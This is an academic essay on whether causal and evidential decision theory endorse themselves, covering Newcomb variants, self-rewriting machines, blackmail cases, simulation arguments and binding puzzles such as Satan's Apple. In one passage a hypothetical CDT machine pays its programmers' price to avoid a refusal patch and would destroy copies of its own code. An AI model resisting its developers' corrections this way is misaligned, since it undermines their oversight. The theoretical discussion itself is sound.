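Their example involves a wealthy machine and an honest researcher who can perfectly predict a machine's actions from its code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them \$150 million unless the machine pays \$100 million to have it deactivated. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when confident that the machine will pay. In the simple version, the researcher hasn't yet obtained the code. A CDT machine that anticipated the threat would commit itself to refusing, and the researcher would not release the virus. If the machine hadn't committed itself and the virus was already out, it would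 pay, because losing \$100 million is better than losing \$150 million.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the machine's original code. The machine knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides what to do. The researcher knows the machine can do this, and works out from the original code whether it will rewrite itself to commit to refusing. The table gives the machine's losses in millions of dollars.

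| | Researcher predicts a commitment and holds back | Researcher predicts no commitment and releases the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to refusing | 0 | 150 |
| Don't commit | 0 | 100 |

The researcher bases the prediction on the old code, so the rewrite has no influence on it. By CDT's standards, committing can't help and may cost an extra \$50 million, so the machine doesn't commit. The researcher foresees this, and the machine loses \$100 million. Since the researcher predicts perfectly, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur, and a machine that committed would have lost nothing.

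A CDT machine would even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose its programmers are about to install a patch that makes it refuse, and it is certain that the virus is coming. It expects to lose \$150 million with the patch and \$100 million without it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay \$49 million to avoid the patch, for a total loss of \$149 million, which is \$1 million less than it would lose with the patch. If it instead assigns probability $r$ to the virus coming, avoiding the patch is worth \$$50r$ million to it.

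Committing earlier to refuse payment doesn't help. Even before the researcher gets the code, the machine can reason that the prediction will depend on an instance of its original self. If that instance commits, the machine's own commitment makes no difference, and if that instance doesn't commit, the machine is better off not committing either. This holds from the moment the machine first runs, so son-of-CDT pays the blackmailer too, as does a version of CDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts. CDT would, however, recommend destroying every archived copy of the original code, because that would causally prevent the prediction.

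Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't give a machine CDT and count on it to repair itself. The machine has reason to get better at hitting its present target but no reason to adopt a different one. They think EDT has a similar problem. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, dxu, reaches the same conclusion about CDT. In dxu's version, two people arrive at a new decision theory through conversation but still take both boxes from any predictor who examined them before the conversation, even one that could predict its outcome.

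The word "repair" implies that something is broken, and a causal theorist can deny that, because the machine ends each step with the best result it could have caused. But the example does show that a designer who wants a machine to withstand this kind of blackmail has to build in that resistance.

### Predictions that no rewrite can influence

Meacham describes a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. The agent can never influence what is in the opaque box, so even a CDT agent able to bind itself to anything takes both boxes and gets \$1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) discuss a variant in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* in which the predictor uses the agent's genes. They point out that CDT would favor one-boxing only from a standpoint before birth, where the agent could imagine choosing its own genes.

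CDT is reflectively stable in this case. At every moment of the agent's life, turning into a one-boxer would cost it \$1,000, so CDT recommends staying as it is. A critic can still point out that one-boxers end up much richer, but that is the old "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, which the argument from reflective stability was supposed to improve on.

Predictions with this structure can come from ordinary records. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor uses records of some kind, perhaps church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, but the people choosing don't know which. EDT recommends taking one box. Neal argues for taking both, because he sees the case as like the smoking lesion. Common causes link a person's choice to the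 records, and whatever those causes are, taking both boxes gains the person an extra \$1,000.

Neal doesn't discuss rewriting, but the example shows that the calculation at the start of this section doesn't always apply. The \$979,000 figure depends on the assumption that the noon predictor would be as accurate about a rewritten agent as about any other. A predictor who relies on last year's bowling scores would be less accurate about a rewritten agent, because rewriting at 11 a.m. doesn't change the scores. CDT therefore gives the agent no more reason to rewrite at 11 a.m. than at 1 p.m. It recommends a rewrite only when the rewrite would change the predictor's evidence.

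### Could the agent be the simulation?

These calculations assume the agent choosing between the boxes knows it is the original and not a simulation. If the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent, the simulated agent will face what look like the same boxes and have the same thoughts about them. A causal theorist can then say the agent should be unsure which of the two it is.

Suppose that it thinks each equally likely, and that a simulated agent wants the original to get the money. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put \$1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs it \$1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

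$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

The agent doesn't need to be so unsure. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever its credence in being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

If this is right, CDT takes one box in the evening without rewriting itself, and it no longer matters whether the simulation ran at 10 a.m. or at noon. The agent does what looked best ex ante, before it made any observations. The reply can also work against Retro Blackmail, although there the agent must have more doubt that it is the original. Suppose the machine thinks it may be the researcher's simulation and expects its counterpart not to commit. Committing saves \$100 million if it is the simulation and loses \$50 million if it is the original, so it should commit if its credence that it is the simulation is above one third.

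According to Neal, the reply depends on two assumptions. The first is functionalism, the view that a process with the right organization has a mind, whatever it is made of. If simulations have no experiences, the agent knows that it isn't one, and the case is no different from one where the prediction is based on bowling scores. The second is that the simulation cares about the original. A simulated agent that expects to vanish and doesn't care what the original receives has nothing to gain either way, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and who can never be sure of not being the original.

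Neal also maintains that a predictor of people could approach perfect accuracy only by simulating their thoughts. On that view, CDT correctly takes both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics and one box when it relies on simulation. CDT would also have no reason to rewrite itself, because a rewrite doesn't influence the statistics and a CDT agent already takes one box when it is simulated.

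This leaves out predictors who respond to an agent's rule without simulating the agent. One might ask people whether they have sworn to take one box, knowing from experience that most of them keep their word. Another might read a machine's code and find the line that determines its choice. These predictors can easily be accurate enough for an agent to gain by rewriting itself at 11 a.m., and the agent seems to have no reason to suspect that it is a simulation.

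To extend the reply to such cases, Cooper and colleagues consider whether an agent should identify with anything that reliably acts as it does, even if nobody is running a simulation. They ask whether some reasonable set of beliefs about who and where one is would always make CDT agree with the policy that is best ex ante. "Best" here has an evidential sense, meaning the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on following it.

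The first step is to consider a predictor that is only 75% accurate, modeled as one that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and does what the simulation indicates. "Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being the simulation. Halfers keep the probability of tails at one half and split it equally between the two agents who exist in that case, which gives 1/4. Thirders count the average number of agents in each position. There are three equally common positions (original after heads, original after tails, simulation after tails), which gives 1/3.

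With the usual sums either answer leads to one box, but raising the sure amount from \$1,000 to \$400,000 separates them. Ex ante, one-boxing is then worth \$750,000 and two-boxing \$650,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is:

- for a thirder: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 ≈ 66,667
- for a halfer: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000 = −50,000

Only the thirder does what is best ex ante. This is an instance of a general result, due to the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, about problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend it to other kinds of dependence. They let each predictor or twin follow a policy that is some function of the agent's own, and prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever this function is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or kinks. A policy $\pi$ is then acceptable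 to CDT exactly when, for every act $a$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi(a)}\, E[u \mid \pi] \;\leq\; 0$$

In words, no slight shift of probability toward any act would raise the ex ante expected utility. The best policy always meets this condition.

Other policies can meet it too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Each time, Theodora acts as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Three policies are acceptable to CDT:

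| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst. Both pass the test because the slope of the payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Always defecting passes because if every other simulated Dorothea defects, one cooperator can't change the majority.

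The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations of the agent and predicts whatever most of them choose. The agent does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. Taking both boxes on rare occasions seldom changes the majority, and it sometimes gets the original agent an extra \$1,000, so the agent averages eight cents more than \$1 million. But by Neal's own equation, an agent who is sure that all its counterparts take both boxes has no reason to do anything else, so it can keep taking both and receive \$1,000.

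So even where the reply works, it shows that CDT permits the best policy, but not that CDT leads the agent to it. An agent that might settle on one of the bad policies would still gain by committing to the good one beforehand, and CDT would recommend this if the commitment came early enough to influence the predictor.

In other cases the reply fails altogether. Cooper and colleagues prove that when the dependence can jump, in some problems no reasonable beliefs make CDT accept the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable if they give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that can't arise. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem has such a jump. He stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes, so a chooser certain to take one box gets the million and one who is 99.9% likely to take it does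 not. The results also require that predictors and twins randomize independently each time they act. Small differences in evidence can also defeat the simpler versions of the reply. For example, if twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colors, each can look down and see which one she is.

### Is the cut-off date a defect?

Where the simulation reply doesn't apply, CDT still recommends turning into son-of-CDT, which treats predictions made before the change differently from those made after it. Many people find this difference absurd. Suppose the agent changes itself at 11:00, and two equally accurate predictors offer it the same sums on the same terms. It very probably gets \$1,000 from the predictor that examined it at 10:59 and \$1,000,000 from the one that examined it at 11:01. If it had first thought about decision theory a few hours earlier, and changed itself then, it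 would have got \$1,000,000 from both.

A causal theorist can fairly reply that 11 a.m. is not an arbitrary cutoff, just as the date of a fire is not an arbitrary cutoff for insuring a house. The agent's rule began to influence predictions in the right direction at 11 a.m., and that should matter in a theory about influence. Anyone who insists on treating the 10:59 predictor the same way is already assuming that a choice can matter to things it doesn't influence, which causal theorists deny. A critic also can't object that CDT rejects itself here, because CDT never recommends one-boxing against the earlier predictor, at 11 a.m. or later.

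The cut-off therefore follows from CDT, and calling it a defect requires another standard, such as how much money each kind of agent ends up with. But this defense supports CDT better than it supports son-of-CDT. By evening the agent can't influence either pair of boxes, yet a son-of-CDT agent leaves \$1,000 behind in one case and takes it in the other, solely because of what it could have influenced that morning. A causal theorist who accepts the principle that led to the cut-off should therefore say that the new rule is worth having but gives irrational advice about the later pair. This leaves open whether a correct theory can recommend such a rule.

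Son-of-CDT would not replace itself, because it judges every possible successor by the standard fixed at 11 a.m., and by that standard it is already the best rule available. It still pays the blackmailer, so anyone who thinks paying is a mistake must require more of a decision theory than stability.

Much of this dispute does not arise for someone building a machine, because the builder's choice of the original code causally influences every later prediction based on that code. Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT recommends paying once a virus is out, but also recommends building machines that refuse. A builder who accepts CDT therefore has causal reasons to build a machine that refuses to pay even the retro-blackmailer. If the builder instead installs CDT and lets the machine rewrite itself, the result is son-of-CDT, with a cut-off at the moment of the first rewrite.

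## Does evidential decision theory recommend itself?

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself, because it already plans to take one box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) illustrates this with a contract that the agent can pay \$300,000 to sign before the prediction. The contract fines the agent \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs, because the fine makes one-boxing its best choice and the predictor will foresee this. An EDT agent refuses, because signing guarantees the million but leaves it with \$700,000 after the fee, and it expects \$990,000 without the contract.

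Whether the prediction has already been made also makes no difference to an EDT agent. At 1 p.m., with the boxes closed, taking one box is still good evidence that the opaque box is full. But finding out what is in the box does make a difference.

### Transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper described a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor follows the same policy as before, but the agent sees the contents before choosing. If it sees the million, the million is there whatever it does, so one box is worth \$1,000,000 and both are worth \$1,001,000. If it sees an empty box, the values are \$0 and \$1,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes either way, and so does CDT.

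An EDT agent can work this out the day before. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, it expects \$11,000 if it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and \$990,000 if it will take one box whatever it sees. It would therefore pay up to \$979,000 to bind itself to one-boxing, just as a CDT agent would in the original problem, where the figures are the same. Meacham uses this case to show that EDT can fail to recommend itself. The agent must commit to one-boxing even if it sees that the box is empty. If it would take one box only on seeing the million, either prediction would come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor would then leave the box empty.

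An EDT agent that can't bind its later choices will pay to stay ignorant. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells lets the agent look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, an agent that looks will take both boxes and expects \$101,000, while one that doesn't look will take one box and expects \$900,000. EDT therefore recommends paying up to \$799,000 not to look. This violates the statistician I. J. Good's principle that it is always rational to gather free evidence before a decision. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out that the agent would rather commit its later self to one-boxing and avoid the fee.

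### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor rewards agents it expects to make a particular choice. Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) gives an example in which nobody does this. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in any game, and before each game the agent must make one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +\$1 | −\$2 |
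| Bet on the Red Sox | −\$1 | +\$2 |

Betting on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70, and betting on the Red Sox has one of −0.70. Over the ten games Meacham uses, these come to \$7 and −\$7. With no other information, an EDT agent bets on the Yankees.

Now suppose that just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both the games and the agent's choices announces whether the agent will win the bet. If the agent hears that it will win, a bet on the Yankees is worth \$1 and a bet on the Red Sox \$2. If it hears that it will lose, the bets are worth −\$2 and −\$1. The Red Sox bet is worth \$1 more in both cases, so an EDT agent takes it every time. Because the Yankees still win nine games out of ten, the expected gain of \$7 becomes an expected loss of \$7. Before the series, the agent would pay up to \$14 to bind itself to betting on the Yankees, or to avoid hearing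 the announcements.

A CDT agent bets on the Yankees throughout, because its bet doesn't affect the game. Arntzenius has to assume that this agent has no opinion about which bet it will make. If it were sure of betting on the Yankees and heard that it would lose, it could infer that the Red Sox were going to win.

### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a machine that trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict the machine from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the machine for \$100 million in exactly two situations:

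- there is no scandal, and the machine would pay if asked
- there is a scandal, and the machine would refuse if asked

The message explains all of this but doesn't reveal which situation has occurred. Given the message, paying implies that there is no scandal, so the machine loses only the \$100 million. Refusing implies that there is one, so it loses \$150 million. EDT recommends paying, although the payment doesn't prevent a scandal.

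Before any message arrives, the machine can compare the two policies. A machine that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and a machine that would refuse gets it only when there is one. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are:

- pay if asked: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- refuse if asked: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

A scandal costs both machines the same amount. The only difference is that the first almost always pays \$100 million as well. So by EDT's own calculation, the machine should be willing to spend up to \$99.6 million to commit to refusing, provided it does so before it hears from the researcher.

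### Where the earlier and later calculations part

In all three cases the agent has a good plan until it learns something. To see why, let $\pi$ be a policy and let $o$ range over the observations the agent might make. The expected utility of following the policy is

$$E[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\; E[U \mid o, \pi]$$

An agent that updates on an observation tries to maximize the second factor for that observation alone. It no longer considers how its policy affects the first factor, the probability of making that observation. This usually does no harm. For example, clouds are equally likely whatever someone plans to do with an umbrella. But here the probabilities depend heavily on the policy.

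| Observation | Probability under the policy EDT prefers beforehand | Probability under the policy an EDT agent follows |
|---|---|---|
| A full transparent box | 99% | 1% |
| "You will win your bet" | 90% | 10% |
| The researcher's message | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The dependence is evidential, so it doesn't matter whether the policy influences the observation.

Arntzenius describes the same conflict as a violation of a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. Roughly, if all an agent will do between now and later is update on evidence, the value it now gives an act should equal the value it expects to give that act later. For an outcome $O$, an act $A$ and possible pieces of information $I_k$, an EDT agent currently uses

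$$P(O \mid A) = \sum_k P(I_k \mid A)\; P(O \mid A, I_k)$$

but the probability it expects to use after learning one of the $I_k$ is

$$\sum_k P(I_k)\; P(O \mid A, I_k)$$

Only the weights can differ, and they are the same if the act is no evidence about what the agent will learn. In Newcomb's problem the act is strong evidence, so an EDT agent now prefers to take one box but knows that it will prefer to take both after looking inside the opaque box. CDT avoids the conflict in this case because it uses the unconditional probability that the opaque box is full, which the agent doesn't expect to rise or fall on average.

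To motivate the principle, Arntzenius imagines a friend who shares someone's values and initial beliefs, has since learned more, and can only give advice. It seems obvious that the person should take the advice. A friend who had looked into the boxes would advise taking both, whatever they had seen. Arntzenius concludes that EDT's initial recommendation to take one box is wrong. But violating the principle shows only that the agent's valuations before and after the observation conflict. Someone who thinks one-boxing is right can instead reject the later valuation and say that the agent should not have let the observation change its choice.

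Acting on an observation can leave an EDT agent worse off even when the observation's probability is the same under every policy. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which a chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that can predict the chooser's strategy, but can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, "Up" is always better. After tails, an EDT agent expects a utility of 44 from "Down" and 34 from "Up", so it says "Down". But this strategy lets the demon infer the result from the announcement, so the agent gets only 40 after heads. If the agent always said "Up", the demon would have to guess at random, and the agent would average 220 after heads.

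An EDT agent averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42, whereas always saying "Up" would average (220 + 34) / 2 = 127. The problem now lies in the second factor of the equation for a policy's value. What the agent would do after tails affects how well it can expect to do after heads, but once it has seen tails, it gives the heads case no weight. Evidential Blackmail involves both kinds of dependence. If no message comes, a machine that would have paid can infer that there is a scandal, and one that would have refused can infer that there isn't.

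### Conditioning on acts and conditioning on policies

A natural repair is to have the agent condition on its whole policy and not just on its next act. Everitt and colleagues define both versions for an agent that makes a series of decisions. The action-evidential value of a policy uses the agent's history and its next act as evidence about what it will observe next. The policy-evidential value also uses everything the agent would do later. The two values are the same when the agent makes only one decision.

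The test case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | \$500,000 | \$990,000 |
| Look, then take both | \$501,000 | \$11,000 |
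| Don't look, take one box | \$990,000 | \$990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | \$11,000 | \$11,000 |

Looking provides no evidence about the contents, so under action-evidential value an agent that looks has an even chance of seeing the million, whatever it does next. Policy-evidential value counts the later one-boxing as evidence from the start, so it ranks looking and then taking one box among the best policies.

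But an agent that uses policy-evidential value won't carry out that policy. After it looks, its history includes what it saw, and taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more. Since Everitt and colleagues only allow policies that the agent would stick to, both kinds of agent choose not to look. To look and still take one box, an agent would need not only to condition on policies but also to keep judging them by the beliefs it had before looking.

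Policy-evidential value can also lead to worse decisions than action-evidential value. In another of their examples, an agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The resulting illness lowers utility by 10, and seeing a doctor prevents it but lowers utility by 4. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and by evidential standards it shouldn't pet the kitten, because petting would be a sign of infection. Skipping the doctor has an action-evidential value of about −4.3, which is worse than −4, so an agent using that value sees the doctor. An agent using policy-evidential value treats its plan not to pet any kittens as evidence that it is healthy. This raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor.

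### The rule EDT would install

An EDT agent that can rewrite itself at time $t$ should adopt the policy

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j P_t(o_j \mid \text{adopt } \pi)\; U(o_j)$$

and follow it from then on. This is the formula for son-of-CDT with a conditional probability in place of the causal one. If the rewrite comes early enough, the new agent takes one transparent box, bets on the Yankees and refuses to pay the researcher.

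Meacham proposes a similar rule, "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, judged by its initial credences and utilities. Meacham admits that, in the transparent case, the evidential version counterintuitively has the agent take an empty box and leave \$1,000 behind when the predictor makes a mistake.

CDT's successor and EDT's successor leave different problems unchanged. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 11 a.m. and chooses in the evening.

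| Situation at 11 a.m. | CDT's successor | EDT's successor |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor examined the agent at 10 a.m., and the agent hasn't seen what is in the boxes | Takes both | Takes one |
| A predictor examined the agent at 10 a.m., and the agent has seen what is in the boxes | Takes both | Takes both |
| A predictor will examine the agent at noon and then show it the boxes | Takes one | Takes one |

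Unlike CDT's successor, EDT's successor exploits correlations set up in its causal past, but it still acts on what the agent had learned before rewriting itself. In Retro Blackmail, for instance, the researcher has the machine's original code before the machine can rewrite itself. An EDT machine still commits to refusing, because the commitment is evidence that the researcher foresaw it and did not release the virus. If the machine already knows that the virus has been released, committing would raise its loss from \$100 million to \$150 million, so it pays.

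EDT's successor also has a cut-off, which can look as odd as CDT's. If the cut-off is 11:00, an agent that sees inside one pair of boxes at 10:59 and an identical pair at 11:01 will take both boxes from the first pair and one from the second.

Rewriting itself earlier would help the agent only if there were a time when it didn't yet know what was in the boxes. Meacham considers an agent whose first credences already include this information. If it follows EDT, it takes both boxes and very probably gets \$1,000, even if it can bind itself from the start. EDT recommends itself here because a rule of taking one box would have looked \$1,000 worse at every moment of the agent's existence. CDT is stable for a similar reason when the prediction is made before the agent's birth.

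Meacham denies that the two cases are equally embarrassing. A CDT agent expects one-boxers to end up richer and takes both boxes anyway, but an EDT agent born knowing the contents never expects one-boxing to earn more. A critic might object that the predictor has, say, an objective 99.9% chance of success, which would make one-boxers richer on average. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know this chance, the critic is taking advantage of its ignorance. If it does know, its initial credences don't match the chances it believes in, and such an agent can be expected to do badly.

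That may be a good answer to a complaint about money, but it also shows that EDT's stability guarantees little in this case. To recommend one-boxing here, a theory would have to set aside even what the agent knew at the start, a change EDT would never recommend to this agent. One of Meacham's suggestions is to use "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence, and updateless theories take a similar approach.

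### Replies on behalf of EDT

Most replies to these examples address a slightly different charge, that people who follow EDT end up poorer. Schwarz discusses one such reply, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in a blog post that shares Lewis's title, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Ahmed, who defends EDT, says that whether an option is foreseeably worse depends on the agent's evidence when it chooses. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million from either choice, and a bettor who knows they will win can foresee \$2 from betting on the Red Sox and only \$1 from betting on the Yankees. Schwarz objects that judging a rule by its expected payoff when the agent chooses, using conditional probabilities, amounts to asking whether the rule agrees with EDT.

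Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, similarly argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. They also call the baseball example subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on when it makes sense to believe that one can affect the past. The example does need to exclude some agents. Suppose an agent would bet on the Red Sox if told it will win its bet, and on the Yankees if told it will lose. Whenever the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would be false. Meacham therefore doesn't let such agents bet.

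The point about populations doesn't help much with self-recommendation. An EDT agent that wants to bind itself before the series is applying EDT's formula to all the evidence it has at the time, not relying on an outsider's statistics. That evidence doesn't yet include an announcement.

Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument is unsound, but offers a replacement. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a \$6,000 check or a \$4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, buy it for \$3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor turns on a light if the box holds the check and it expects the agent to take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and it expects the agent to buy. In the other two cases it tosses another coin to set the light. If the predictor is perfect, the evidential expected values are:

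| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | \$3,000 | −\$3,667 |
| Take it for free | \$2,667 | −\$4,000 |

An EDT agent that sees the light will buy the box either way, for an average loss of \$2,000. Without seeing the light, it would take the box for free and gain \$1,000 on average. It therefore pays Wells's \$2,000 fee for not looking and ends up losing \$1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains \$1,000 on average. The difference can't be explained by the predictor favoring one kind of agent, because a coin decided what was in the box.

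Weatherson reports that Ahmed considers this comparison unfair because the two agents start with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists are happy to compare winnings. Even without the comparison, an EDT agent can see that it would be better off if it were bound to take the box for free.

A more ambitious reply, along the lines of Ellery Eells's defense of EDT, is that an agent who understands its own reasoning won't find these correlations. If a lesion causes smoking by causing an urge to smoke, someone who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds none. Soares and Fallenstein say that this defense doesn't apply to Evidential Blackmail. The researcher there is a perfect predictor, so refusing to pay after receiving a message implies a scandal, however well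 the machine knows its own inclinations.

The defense is more promising if the researcher is fallible and the machine understands its own code well enough to know what the researcher predicted. If the researcher predicted that it would pay, the message means there is no scandal, and refusing saves \$100 million. If the researcher predicted that it would refuse, the scandal has already happened, and paying would only add to the loss. The machine refuses in both cases, so it does not need to bind itself.

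Isaacs and Levinstein give an example with no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is 90% likely to be red after tails and 90% likely to be green after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay \$1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he would make the same choice each time.

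If John sees red and doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, this may be the second round, after a green light in the first, and then the chance is only 50%. His overall confidence if he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%, so EDT tells him to pay. Yet before the first light, he would have seen that paying leaves the chance of torture at 50% and costs him money. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning depends on a disputed view about how to update when one doesn't know what time it is. On a rival view, John learns from seeing red only that at least one of the lights is red, and he has no reason to pay.

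The appeal to self-knowledge also has a drawback. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions philosophers who think that deliberating agents should treat all their acts as evidentially independent of the past. An EDT agent that did this would not pay the researcher in Evidential Blackmail. But it would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and before the prediction it would want to rewrite itself for the same reason a CDT agent would.

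## Is it a fault in a theory that its followers need to bind themselves?

A CDT agent expecting Newcomb's predictor and an EDT agent expecting transparent boxes would both pay up to \$979,000 to bind themselves to taking one box. Defenders of the two theories can reply that this only shows how useful binding is. An agent that can't bind itself may lose money without having reasoned badly, just as one that can't swim may drown without having reasoned badly. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends a reply of this kind using a puzzle that involves no predictor.

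### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on forever. In a minute he will offer Eve the first piece, which is half the apple. He will offer her the second piece 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he will have offered her every piece two minutes from now. In Meacham's version, the utility of eating a piece equals its size. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, which costs her 10 units. The utility of taking a set $S$ of pieces is therefore

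$$U(S) = \sum_{n \in S} \frac{1}{2^n} \;-\; \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } S \text{ is infinite} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When Satan offers the first piece, Eve doesn't need to know which of the others she will take. Let $x$ be the total size of the other pieces she takes.

| | She takes finitely many others | She takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first piece | $x + 1/2$ | $x + 1/2 - 10$ |
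| Refuse it | $x$ | $x - 10$ |

Taking the piece is better by 1/2 in both columns, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. So if Eve believes that her decisions neither influence nor provide evidence about one another, she should take each piece according to both CDT and EDT. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have got 0 by refusing every piece, and almost 1 by stopping after the first hundred.

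Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve could easily avoid expulsion if she had to decide about the whole apple at once. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and their green pants go better with everything than any other pants do. They should wear the green pants, because some outfit must be best and any outfit without the green pants could be improved. But no set of pieces is best for Eve. She can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and she is expelled if she takes any infinite set. So she isn't required to take each piece that would improve her total. She should pick some large finite number of pieces, although no particular number is the right one.

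When she decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on her control over her later choices. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, but is confident that taking the first piece would cause her to take them all and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. This influence has to be extremely reliable, because if she had even a one in ten million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

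Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she can revise the plan when the next piece arrives, and taking that piece will still be better than refusing it. To make this easier to accept, they imagine her choices being made by infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and care only about her interests. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so should take piece 37. Together, the advisors get her expelled, though none of them could have done better for her. An advisor who followed EDT and thought the others reasoned the same way might refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and don't accept this similarity as a reason to refuse.

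The puzzle can arise without a penalty for greed. In another of their examples, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers an infinite series of bets on when that will happen.

| | Outcome if the first tails comes on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +\$3 | void | void | \$1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −\$4 | +\$9 | void | \$0.25 |
| Bet 3 | void | −\$10 | +\$21 | \$0.125 |

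Every bet in the series has a positive expected value, but anyone who accepts them all is certain to lose \$1. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for instance, the bettor wins \$9 on the second bet and loses \$10 on the third.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that such agents are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They reject the idea that a series of choices could be irrational when each choice in it is rational. Agents only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so a standard for the whole series would give them no motive to act differently. Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to choose it when the options are whole plans, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each step. On Arntzenius and colleagues' view, stopping after a hundred pieces is choosable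 for Eve but not implementable.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes the verdict of Arntzenius and colleagues into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues don't state the principle in their paper, but they confirmed to Meacham that they hold it.

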